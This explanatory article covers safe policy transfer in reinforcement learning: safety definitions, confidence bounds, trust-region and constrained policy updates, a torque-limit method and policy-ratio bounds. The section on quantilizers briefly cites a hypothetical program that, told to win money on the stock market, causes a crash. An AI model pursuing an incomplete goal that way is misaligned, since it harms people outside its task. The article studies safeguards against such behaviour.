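# Safe policy transfer and policy-ratio constraints in reinforcement learning: what the probabilistic guarantees cover and where they stop

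## What policy transfer is and what a safety guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot's control program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. Policy transfer means adapting a policy that already works to a new reward, task or environment. It often takes much less training than starting from scratch, and engineers who train a robot in a simulator almost always need it, because the robot must eventually work in a real building. But the further training pursues the new reward and does nothing to ensure that the robot keeps avoiding collisions as it did under the old policy. Research on safe policy transfer seeks ways to change the policy while keeping its risk below a stated limit. The existing policy,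 whose safety has already been measured, is called the base policy, and the adapted policy is called the new policy.

### Episodes and trajectories

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution μ of starting states, a reward for each step, and the dynamics p(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The dynamics depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

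Take a wheeled robot that must cross a room to a goal without entering a hazard, a circular patch of floor. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, tested their method on a simulated version of this task. The state holds the robot's position, speed and sensor readings, and an action sets its drive force and its turn. One run from start to finish is an episode, the number of decisions in it is the episode length T, and the sequence of states and actions is the trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product:

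μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

with one factor of π and one of p for each decision. Cloete and colleagues assume, as much of this work does, that the engineers know neither μ nor p. They can run a policy and record what happens, but the policy's own factors are the only part of the product that they can compute.

### Three kinds of transfer

Engineers take a base policy that proved safe on a source task and adapt it to a downstream task. The two tasks may differ in any component of the decision process, as Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their example of a simulated two-legged runner, a transfer may change the range of joint torques, the physics or how a run is scored. For safety, it matters most whether the reward, the dynamics or the hazards have changed.

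The mildest case is a new reward with the same dynamics. For example, the robot crosses the same room, but its owner now wants it to arrive sooner. The reward does not appear in the product above, so the base policy is exactly as safe as before, and the risk can change only through the factors of π. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a transfer method for this setting and proved guarantees about the transferred policy's reward, but not its safety, before any learning on the new task.

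Suppose instead that somebody has polished the floor, which changes the factors of p. The base policy may now slide into the hazard, even though the policy itself is unchanged. Methods designed for a new reward are little help here. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) reports that even a slight change of environment can spoil their performance. A safety bound is still possible if we know something about the size of the change. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies a policy designed on a simplified model of a machine and then moved to the full machine, where a lower-level controller carries out the policy's commands with some error. Its main theorem gives a minimum probability of staying safe up to time T, and that minimum rises as the controller's tracking error falls.

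A new task can also bring new hazards. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) use a grid world called Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses ice with holes in it. The holes are in different places in the source and downstream tasks, so a path that was safe in the old layout may run through a hole in the new one, and no record from the old layout can reveal this. (Formally, the dynamics also change, because a fall ends the episode.) "Safe" is therefore ambiguous, since the new policy might avoid the old holes and fall into the new ones. Anisimov and colleagues set out to preserve safety on the source task.

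### Four meanings of "safe"

The most common definition of safety limits an expected cost. Each step has a cost, for instance 1 if the robot stands in the hazard and 0 otherwise, and a policy counts as safe if the expected sum over an episode stays below a threshold. A decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. They attribute the popularity of this one to the cost having the same structure as the reward, which allows much of the existing mathematics to carry over. The definition suits quantities that add up over time. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of the energy an electric car uses before it reaches a charging station. The definition suits collisions less well, particularly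 in versions that discount later costs. At a discount factor of 0.99, a collision after fifty steps counts about 0.6 times as much as one at the start.

A per-step rate is the share of visited states that are unsafe. When all episodes have the same length, this rate is proportional to the undiscounted expected cost. When lengths vary, the same rate means a higher expected cost in longer episodes. For example, a rate of 1 percent means one unsafe state in an episode of 100 states and ten in an episode of 1,000.

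The violation probability is the probability that an episode breaks the safety property at any point. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state of the episode lies in the safe set. An episode that enters the hazard briefly counts the same as one that stays there for a long time. The safety property can include more than avoiding hazards; Cloete and colleagues also count an episode as a violation if the robot fails to reach the goal in time.

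Anisimov and colleagues define safety by state rather than by episode. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there could lead directly to an unsafe state, and a policy is safe if its most probable action is safe in every safety-critical state. They assume the deployed agent always takes its most probable action.

Four imaginary policies for the robot, in episodes of 100 states, show how far these definitions come apart.

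| Policy | Expected cost | Per-step rate | Violation probability | Safe action in every critical state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips the hazard for one step in every episode | 1 | 1% | 100% | No |
| Takes a bend too fast, skids into the hazard in 2% of episodes and stays for 50 steps | 1 | 1% | 2% | No |
| Would turn into the hazard from a corner that it never visits | 0 | 0% | 0% | No |
| Favours the safe action everywhere, but draws its actions at random and turns into the hazard for one step with probability 0.01 at one bend | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | Yes |

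The clipping policy and the skidding policy have the same expected cost, so any limit on expected cost that allows one also allows the other. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) mainly objects that a cost limit can accept violations in every trajectory if their total cost is low enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that robot specifications often concern the probability of a collision during an episode, and that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on that probability. Researchers used costs anyway because training algorithms follow gradients, and Chen and colleagues believed that no one had given an explicit gradient for the violation probability before their 2022 paper.

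The critical-state definition can make a policy look safer or less safe than its violation probability does, and the experiments of Anisimov and colleagues include both cases. After unconstrained retraining on a second Frozen Lake layout, policies still chose safely in 88 percent of the first layout's critical states, but only 10 percent of their episodes on that layout were safe, evidently because the few wrong choices lay on their route. In another grid world, where the agent collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones, retrained policies chose safely in 93 percent of critical states, and all their episodes were safe.

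Limiting the per-step rate also limits the violation probability. The probability that at least one state is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each state is unsafe, which is the expected number of unsafe states. In an episode with T + 1 states, a rate of at most δ/(T + 1) therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most δ. For the robot's 100 states, a 1 percent target requires a rate of at most 0.01 percent, which the last policy in the table just meets. However, a policy can meet the probability target without meeting this rate limit. The skidding policy has a violation probability of 2 percent, but its rate is fifty times the limit for a 2 percent target. Enforcing the rate limit may therefore exclude policies that meet the probability target, and Chen and colleagues prove that the best reward attainable under the rate limit is never higher than under the probability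 limit and may be lower. If the episode ends at the first contact and contact costs 1, without discounting, expected cost and violation probability are equal.

### Violation probability, confidence and the time of the bound

Engineers cannot observe a violation probability directly, so they run the policy, count the failures and infer an upper limit. Their confidence in that limit is a second probability. In the form that Cloete and colleagues use, if N independent episodes all satisfy the property, then with confidence 1 − β the violation probability is at most ε, where β = (1 − ε)^N. This follows because, if the true violation probability were above ε, the chance of N episodes in a row without a violation would be below (1 − ε)^N.

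With 300 clean episodes and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.049, so the engineers can state with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 episode in 100 goes wrong. The 1 in 100 refers to the robot's future episodes, and the remaining 5 percent is the chance that a policy that fails more often than that would have passed the test by luck. From the same record, they could claim a violation probability of at most 2 percent with 99.8 percent confidence. To claim at most 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 3,000 clean episodes.

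Guarantees about expected cost have the same two layers. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy chosen for execution keeps its expected cost within the limit, but an individual trajectory may still exceed that limit. Confidence also falls as the number of updates grows. Mestres and colleagues bound the constraint violation over K successive policy updates. If each update has a 0.001 probability of a misleading sample, their guarantee for 100 updates holds with probability at least 0.9.

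All such records are evidence about the policy that produced them, under the dynamics and starting states of the test. After an adaptation, the engineers can run fresh episodes with the new policy and compute a posterior bound. This needs no theory of how the two policies are related, but the engineers have to run an untested policy, and training produces another one at every update. A prior bound combines the base policy's record with a limit on the change, so the engineers can compute it before the new policy runs, without exposing anyone to danger. Its value depends entirely on the argument that relates the new policy's risk to the base policy's, and even a correct argument can give a vacuous bound, such as a violation probability of at most 1.

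### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A prior bound of this kind requires a measure of how much the policy changes. Let π₀ be the base policy and π₁ the new one. For a single state, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in that state is the average of ln(π₁(a)/π₀(a)) over actions drawn from π₁, or Σ π₁(a) ln(π₁(a)/π₀(a)), measured in nats. The maximum policy ratio α is an upper limit on π₁(a)/π₀(a), which for a whole policy must hold over all states and actions. The calculation below uses the smallest possible α, which is the largest ratio that occurs.

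At the bend beside the hazard, the base policy turns in with probability 0.01 and drives on with probability 0.99. After adaptation, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98.

- Total variation distance: 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.
- KL divergence of new from base: 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0139 − 0.0099, or about 0.004 nats.
- Maximum policy ratio: 0.02/0.01 = 2, since the ratio for driving on is only 0.99.

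The risk at the bend has doubled, but the distance and the divergence are still close to zero. The total variation distance correctly limits the added risk to 0.01, which is exactly the increase. But a tolerance of 0.01 looks small even though it equals the entire risk that the engineers had measured. If the probability of a dangerous action had instead gone from 0.50 to 0.51, the distance would again be 0.01, but the ratio would be 1.02, a 2% increase in risk. A limit on the factor of increase is therefore more informative for rare events.

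If the base policy never turns in, any positive probability under the new policy makes the ratio infinite. The KL divergence in this direction is also infinite, but the total variation distance is only 0.02 if the new policy turns in with probability 0.02. An infinite value is reasonable here because the base policy's record contains no instance of the action, and so no evidence about its consequences.

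Cloete and colleagues limit the maximum policy ratio, which gives a bound on the new policy's violation probability that is "known prior to deploying or even training the adapted policy". But Anisimov and colleagues, citing that work among others, write that such methods are "unable to provide a priori guarantees of safety" and leave users to test the updated policy at considerable expense.

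## Limiting the average change in a policy

Cloete and colleagues limit the largest ratio between two policies. An older line of work, dating back to 2002, limits the average change instead. Its theorems concern expected reward but apply equally to expected cost. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, the basic reason for keeping updates small is that similar policies lead to similar states, so one policy's record is a good guide to the other's performance.

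### The performance difference between two policies

The argument uses a quantity called the advantage. Suppose the robot is in state s. The advantage A₀(s, a) is the expected future cost if the robot takes action a now and follows the base policy π₀ afterwards, minus the expected future cost if it follows π₀ from the start. A positive value means that the action makes matters worse. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy, with a cost t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any two policies

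J(π₁) − J(π₀) = average over trajectories of π₁ of [A₀(s₀, a₀) + γA₀(s₁, a₁) + γ²A₀(s₂, a₂) + …]

The proof uses V₀(s), the expected future cost of π₀ from state s. A₀(s, a) equals the cost of the step plus γ times V₀ of the next state, minus V₀(s), averaged over the next state. When we add the discounted advantages along a trajectory, every V₀ term cancels except the first, leaving the trajectory's total cost minus V₀(s₀). The average of that difference is J(π₁) − J(π₀).

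The robot at the bend provides a simple check, assuming that it passes the bend once, turning in costs 1, nothing else changes and there is no discounting. The base policy turns in with probability 0.01, so turning in has an advantage of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and driving on has an advantage of −0.01. A new policy that turns in with probability 0.02 has an expected advantage at the bend of 0.02 × 0.99 − 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.01, which equals the increase in expected cost from 0.01 to 0.02.

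The formula averages over trajectories of the new policy, which nobody has run yet. The engineers know both policies, so they can reweight the actions in the old record by the policy ratio, but correcting the states would require knowing the dynamics. The usual solution is a surrogate, an estimate that combines the new policy's actions with the states that the base policy visited. The surrogate and the true cost change at the same rate when the change in the policy is very small, but a larger change introduces an error that the theory has to bound.

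### Why the error grows with the square of the horizon

Kakade and Langford bounded the error for one kind of update. At each step, their new policy follows some candidate policy with probability w and the old policy otherwise. Until the candidate first acts, the agent reaches the same states as it would have under the old policy. The probability that the candidate has acted before step t is 1 − (1 − w)ᵗ, or about wt when w is small, and the surrogate can be wrong only in those cases. Kakade and Langford state that a two-state example attains their bound for every w, but they do not give the example.

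Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies. Suppose that the total variation distance between the two policies is at most v in every state. Then we can run both policies from the same random numbers in such a way that, in any given state, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − v. The probability that they have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1 − v)ᵗ. Let M be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. In a single state, the expected advantage of the new policy is at most 2Mv in size, so the surrogate's error at step t is at most 4Mv times the probability of an earlier disagreement. Using the approximation vt for that probability and adding up the discounted steps gives

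error ≤ 4Mv × v × (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = 4Mγv² / (1 − γ)²

1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that still matter after discounting. At γ = 0.99 it is 100. The horizon appears squared because a disagreement can happen at any of about 100 steps and then affect the cost at every later step. M may also grow with the horizon, since a single mistake with lasting consequences can add as much as 1/(1 − γ) to the discounted cost.

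The bound on the surrogate's error grows with the square of v, which is the best argument for small updates. Halving the change in the policy roughly halves the surrogate's predicted gain but cuts the error bound to a quarter. Therefore, if a change looks like an improvement on the old policy's data, some smaller version of it is guaranteed to be an improvement. This argument works for neural networks, needs no model of the dynamics, and uses only data from the old policy.

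The last line of Schulman and colleagues' proof loosens the bound. The line before it has the tighter expression 4Mγv² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − v))), which is about 24M when v = 0.07 and γ = 0.99, whereas the final formula gives 194M. The tighter expression grows with the square of the horizon only while v is much smaller than 1 − γ. For larger changes, the two policies will almost certainly have chosen different actions within the horizon, and the expression grows only in proportion to the horizon.

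### What trust region methods do in practice

To turn the theorem into an algorithm, Schulman and colleagues replaced v² with the KL divergence, which is never smaller. Under the theorem, the algorithm should then maximise the surrogate reward minus a penalty of 4Mγ/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL divergence in any state. At γ = 0.99 the coefficient is 39,600M. An update with a largest KL divergence of 0.01 nats would incur a penalty of 396M, so the algorithm would hardly change the policy.

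Their practical method, TRPO, drops the penalty and instead keeps each update within a trust region, with a KL limit of 0.01 in all their experiments. The limit applies to the average KL divergence over visited states, because constraining every state separately would be impractical. TRPO also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. A line search then shortens any step that fails to improve the surrogate or exceeds the KL limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

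TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk with γ = 0.99, while a similar method with a fixed penalty could not make the hopper or the walker move forward. Schulman and colleagues could test the stricter limit on the largest KL divergence only on a simple pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower. They concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect. But these experiments measured reward, and a limit on the average that works well enough for reward may still allow rare dangerous behavior.

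Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions in an episode, one of them at the bend. The new policy matches the base policy everywhere except at the bend, where it turns into the hazard with probability 0.35 instead of 0.01. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy is about 0.97 nats at the bend and zero elsewhere, so the average is below 0.01. The new policy therefore stays inside the trust region even though it is 35 times as likely to turn into the hazard. The KL limit treats a change at the bend the same as an equally large change on a harmless stretch of floor.

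The limit also applies to one update at a time. For the locomotion tasks, Schulman and colleagues ran 200 updates, and each kept the new policy close only to the previous one. If a policy draws its actions from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows the mean to move by about 0.14 standard deviations. After 200 such moves in the same direction, the mean has shifted by 28 standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the original policy is about 400 nats. In these papers the "old policy" is the previous iterate, so their theorems do little to bound an adapted policy's distance from the base policy that was originally tested.

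Later work has kept most of these compromises. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (September 2026) restates the 2015 guarantee and, like TRPO, replaces the worst-case maximum with an average over a batch. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of Kakade and Langford's method for function approximators, such as neural networks, yet keeps its guarantee at every step.

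### The worst case after one constrained update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to safety costs. Its algorithm, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward, subject to a surrogate expected cost of at most d and an average KL divergence of at most κ. According to the abstract, CPO has "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration".

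The guarantee starts from a sharper form of the 2015 bound, which uses the average total variation distance over the states that the old policy visits. Let M now be the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any single state. The true expected cost can exceed the surrogate by at most

2γM/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance)

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A second inequality, due to Jensen, extends this to averages over states, so the average distance is at most √(κ/2). *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already derived this step for TRPO. Since CPO keeps the surrogate cost at or below d, we get

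J(π₁) ≤ d + √(2κ) γM / (1 − γ)²

Now take κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and M = 0.1. This M is modest. We would get it if, in the worst state, the new policy were ten percentage points more likely to touch the hazard for one step. The permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If each step has a cost of at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is vacuous even when d = 0.

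It is not vacuous for every horizon. With the same κ and M, the calculation gives:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Permitted excess over the limit | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14,100 | 1,000 |

The excess becomes larger than the largest possible cost at a horizon of about 72 steps. The engineers would need a KL limit of about 0.0000005, about 20,000 times smaller than the usual one, to reduce the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 with M still at 0.1. A smaller update would probably lower M too, so this calculation overstates the problem somewhat. But M is a maximum over all states, including those the old policy never visited, so engineers cannot measure it from sampled trajectories.

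The excess does not accumulate across updates, because CPO re-estimates the current policy's cost at each update and compares it with the same limit d. These estimates require running every intermediate policy, including any that exceeds the limit.

Achiam and colleagues derived an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly by subtracting a large enough penalty for moving away from the old policy, but they expected its steps to be too small when γ is close to 1. In practice, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost rather than relying on the worst-case formula to keep the robots safe. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. If the policy has already broken the limit and no permitted step would repair it, CPO makes a recovery update that ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. For most tasks, they also added a safety margin, an extra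 cost equal to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

The experiments tested CPO on a simulated point mass, four-legged robot and simple humanoid. In one task the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In another it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it in the point-mass tasks. The primal-dual method used for comparison, which adjusts a penalty gradually as violations occur, often overshot the limit before it settled. Results with fixed penalties depended heavily on the penalty's size. For the four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. The safety margin improved compliance with the true limit, although CPO came close to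 complying even without it.

These results are good evidence that small, constrained updates usually behave far better than the worst case. But they were measured on policies that had already run, so they can't replace a bound established beforehand. Later constrained methods leave the same gap. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) also finds that the theoretical coefficients lead to very small steps, so it uses a KL limit and a line search instead. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a new worst-case bound that has the same squared horizon and, like CPO's, omits the error in estimating costs from samples.

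### Clipping does not cap the ratio

Many engineers avoid the KL constraint and use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is easier to implement. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced an objective that clips the policy ratio to an interval around 1, for instance from 0.8 to 1.2. Even with this clipping, a trained policy can make an action more than 1.2 times as likely as before.

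Clipping changes the objective but does not directly limit how far the policy moves. If an action turned out better than expected, the objective for that sample rises as the action becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2, and then stays flat. Beyond that point, the sample pushes the ratio neither up nor down. But the other samples in the batch continue to change the same neural network, and their combined effect can push the ratio well past 1.2.

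*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) analysed this effect and concluded that PPO "could not strictly bound the likelihood ratio". It proved that a ratio already outside the interval can move further out, and reported that ratios above 4 occur in practice. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) cites a result that the KL divergence has no guaranteed limit either. So running PPO doesn't guarantee the limit on average change that this section's bounds require, or the maximum ratio that Cloete and colleagues require.

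A KL constraint does not limit the policy ratio either, because the divergence can stay close to zero while a rare action becomes many times more likely.

### From a KL limit to a torque limit

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, used the KL limit differently. They accepted that a policy may misbehave while it adapts to a new environment, and tried to limit the damage by restricting the force of the robot's motors. Their robot, a two-armed research robot called the PR2, had to swirl a cup in a horizontal circle without tipping it. They trained the policy in a simulator, then continued training in an environment with different physics.

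They assume that damage can occur only when the cup tilts beyond a certain angle. The unsafety rate p is the per-step rate at which this happens. If an unsafe step can cause at most some maximum damage, then the expected damage is at most p times that maximum. They further assume that the maximum is proportional to the torque limit T, which applies to every joint. After absorbing the constant of proportionality into the damage limit D, the safety condition is

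p × T ≤ D

An unreliable robot may therefore keep operating as long as its torque limit is low, and the limit rises as the robot becomes more reliable. Held and colleagues initially set the limit below D, so the condition holds even if every step is unsafe.

Each round of training then has five steps:

1. Run the current policy under the current torque limit and measure p.
2. Update the policy with TRPO, under a KL limit κ.
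3. Predict how much p could rise because the torque limit will change.
4. Predict how much p could rise because the policy has changed.
5. Add both predicted rises to p and set the new torque limit to D divided by the total.

The policy draws each torque from a Gaussian distribution, and the control program reduces any draw beyond the limit to the limit. If the limit rises, those draws can produce larger torques. For the torque prediction in step 3, Held and colleagues take the probability of a draw beyond the old limit, averaged over recently visited states, and assume that all such draws could be unsafe. They use the same figure no matter how little the limit rises, and even when it falls.

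For the policy prediction in step 4, they compare the old and new Gaussians. The area that the two curves share is the part of the behaviour that has stayed the same. One minus that overlap is the part that has changed, and they assume that all of it could be unsafe. This quantity is the total variation distance again. If both Gaussians have standard deviation σ and their means are m apart, the KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to κ gives m = σ√(2κ). The two curves cross halfway between the means, so

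overlap = 2Φ(−√(κ/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For κ = 0.05, the value that they used while adapting the policy, √(κ/2) is 0.158 and Φ(−0.158) is 0.437. The overlap is 0.874, and the predicted rise is 0.126. The arm has seven joints, but the result is the same. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the KL divergence for Gaussians in several dimensions, and with equal variances the overlap still depends only on κ.

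Suppose D = 0.5, the current torque limit is 1 newton-metre, the measured unsafety rate is 0.10 and the torque prediction is 0.05. The total is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.126 = 0.276, so the formula gives a limit of 0.5/0.276, or about 1.8. A separate rule caps each increase at 5 percent, so the new limit is 1.05. If the measured rate had been 0.40, the total would have been 0.576 and the limit would have dropped to 0.87.

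### How the torque method performed

In the simulated tests, the masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller than in training. The torque limit started at 0.1 newton-metres and could rise to 3. Under the 5 percent rule, reaching 3 takes at least 70 updates, or 350 episodes at five per update. Held and colleagues ran each variant with five random seeds. With a fixed limit of 3 newton-metres, the estimated damage was large in the early rounds, while the adaptive method kept it below D.

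They then tested the method without the torque prediction, without the policy prediction and without both. The estimated damage exceeded the limit in all three cases and stayed below it only with the full method. This shows that the measured rate alone leaves too little room for error. It is weaker evidence for the reasoning behind the policy prediction, which depends only on κ and is therefore 0.126 at every update. An arbitrary margin of similar size might have worked equally well, but the experiments did not include one.

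On the real PR2, friction was much higher than in the simulator, so Held and colleagues raised all the policy's torques by 30 percent, halved its variance and started with a torque limit of 1.8. All three runs stayed below the damage limit D, set at 1.3. But the starting torque limit was above D, so the precaution of starting below D no longer applied. The condition would have failed in the first round if more than 72 percent of the steps had been unsafe.

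In most of these experiments, "damage" means the product p × T, which the method itself controls. The exception is a test that counted almonds spilled from a full cup. Over five repeats of 10,000 time steps (8.3 minutes) each, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the adaptive method and 18.2 without any torque limit, a statistically significant difference. The test did not compare the method with a fixed low torque limit, which might have reduced spillage as much.

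### Where the torque method's assumptions could fail

The most serious weakness is the assumption that the robot keeps visiting the same states. The prediction of 0.126 covers a change in the action at a single step, but a tilted cup is usually the result of many earlier actions. If two policies disagree with probability 0.126 at each step, as in the coupling argument of Schulman and colleagues, they have probably disagreed at least once after six steps, or 0.3 seconds. On average, about 96 percent of a 200-step episode comes after the first disagreement, so the unsafety rate could rise by as much as 0.96 instead of 0.126.

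This worst case is very pessimistic for a robot arm. A KL divergence of 0.05 moves the mean torque by less than a third of a standard deviation, and an arm that pushes slightly harder for a moment will usually follow nearly the same path. Held and colleagues also limited torque increases to 5 percent, partly to keep the visited states similar. These are sensible physical reasons to expect the method to work, and the simulations support them, but they do not prove that 0.126 is an upper bound.

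The assumption of equal variances matters much less. By Pinsker's inequality, any two distributions with a KL divergence of 0.05 have a total variation distance of at most 0.158, so the Gaussian estimate can be too low by at most about 0.03.

The KL limit holds only on average over states, but this causes no error as long as the visited states stay the same. Total variation distance rises more and more slowly as KL divergence grows, so its average is no higher when the policy changes unevenly across states than when it changes evenly. If the new policy spends more time in the states where it has changed most, the old average no longer describes its behaviour.

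The measured unsafety rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only five episodes and the method adds no margin for sampling error. Even if none of the five contained an unsafe step, the formula from the previous section would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that at most 45 percent of episodes contain one. Steps within an episode are closely related, so the 1,000 individual steps do not count as 1,000 independent samples. A margin for sampling error could therefore be larger than the two predicted rises combined. Held and colleagues saw this effect when they varied D. Some trials went above the limit, which they attributed to the randomness of the policy in small batches. With larger batches, all their experiments stayed below it.

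Finally, the method assumes that damage is proportional to torque. Held and colleagues leave the true relationship open and note that other formulas would fit the same scheme. The choice of formula can matter a lot. Suppose the torque limit T rises thirtyfold, from 0.1 to 3, while the unsafety rate p falls to a thirtieth. The product p × T is unchanged, so the method rates the robot as equally safe. But if damage grew with the square of the torque, the expected damage would be thirty times higher. The CPO paper, which Held co-wrote, says of the torque method that its assumptions "restrict the applicability" of the approach.

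## Limiting the largest ratio between the new policy and the old

The torque method assumes that the robot keeps visiting the same states after an update. A limit on the maximum policy ratio α makes that assumption unnecessary. If no action becomes more than α times as likely in any state, then any trajectory can become only a limited number of times as likely, even if it passes through states that the base policy rarely reached. The engineers can calculate that limit without knowing the dynamics.

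### One decision

Start with a robot that makes a single decision. Let E be the set of actions that send it into the hazard. The probability that the new policy picks one of them is the sum of π₁(a) over E. If π₁(a) ≤ απ₀(a) for every action, then

P₁(E) = Σ π₁(a) ≤ α Σ π₀(a) = αP₀(E)

The inequality holds for every set of actions, so using it doesn't require knowing which actions E contains. It also extends to outcomes that depend partly on chance after an action is chosen. If an action leads to a crash only some of the time, a crash is still at most α times as likely under the new policy as under the old, as long as each action's chance of leading to a crash stays the same.

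When the hazard is unknown, no weaker condition is enough. Suppose the new policy makes one action three times as likely. If that is the only dangerous action, the risk triples, however little the rest of the policy has changed.

Jessica Taylor built a decision rule on this inequality in *Quantilizers* (2016), while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The rule addresses agents that pursue an incomplete goal too effectively. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a program that is told to win money on the stock market and causes a crash along the way. Taylor starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and draws an action at random from what remains. With q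 = 0.1, it discards 90 percent of the probability and scales up the rest tenfold, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely. The expected harm from anything the designers forgot to include is then at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems, including one that no strategy with the same maximum ratio has a better worst case than the quantilizer. In a single decision, a policy limited to a maximum ratio of α = 1.12 can therefore do no better than to drop the worst 11 percent of the base policy's actions and scale up the probabilities of the rest. A strategy that ever takes an action with zero base probability has no guarantee. When the action is a continuous quantity such as a force, this excludes every policy that always picks one exact value, because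 a smooth base distribution gives any exact value a probability of zero.

Taylor's guarantee also requires a limit on how good the forgotten effects can be. Without one, large benefits might offset equally large harms in the base distribution's average, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Violation probabilities avoid this problem because each episode either breaks the safety property or does not, and no episode can offset a violation in another.

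According to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition weakens the inequality because the factors from each decision multiply. Ten decisions by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

### From one decision to an episode

Cloete and colleagues accept the multiplication and keep the ratio close to 1. Their main result is

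violation probability of the new policy ≤ ε × α^T

where ε is an upper limit on the base policy's violation probability. The theorem has five conditions:

- The starting states have the same distribution μ under both policies.
- The dynamics p are the same, and depend only on the current state and action.
- In every state, including states that the base policy never visited, π₁(a | s) ≤ απ₀(a | s) for every action.
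- The safety property is the same, and an episode has at most T decisions.
- The limit ε is correct for the base policy over episodes of that length.

The proof can start from the product formula for the probability of a trajectory. Dividing the new policy's product by the base policy's cancels the factors of μ and p, which are identical in both, and leaves one policy ratio per decision. There are at most T of these ratios and none exceeds α, so no trajectory is more than α^T times as likely under the new policy as it was under the base policy. Adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories that violate the property gives the theorem. Because p cancels, the engineers don't need a model of the floor or the motors.

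The published proof reaches the same result by working forward in time. Cloete and colleagues consider the probability that a trajectory passes through a given sequence of regions, such as "clear floor, clear floor, hazard". Suppose that after t decisions the new policy's probability for such a sequence is at most α^t times the base policy's. The next decision adds at most one more factor of α, so after T decisions the factor is at most α^T. Many sequences can lead to a violation, but each trajectory follows only one, so their probabilities add up and the same bound holds for the total probability of a violation.

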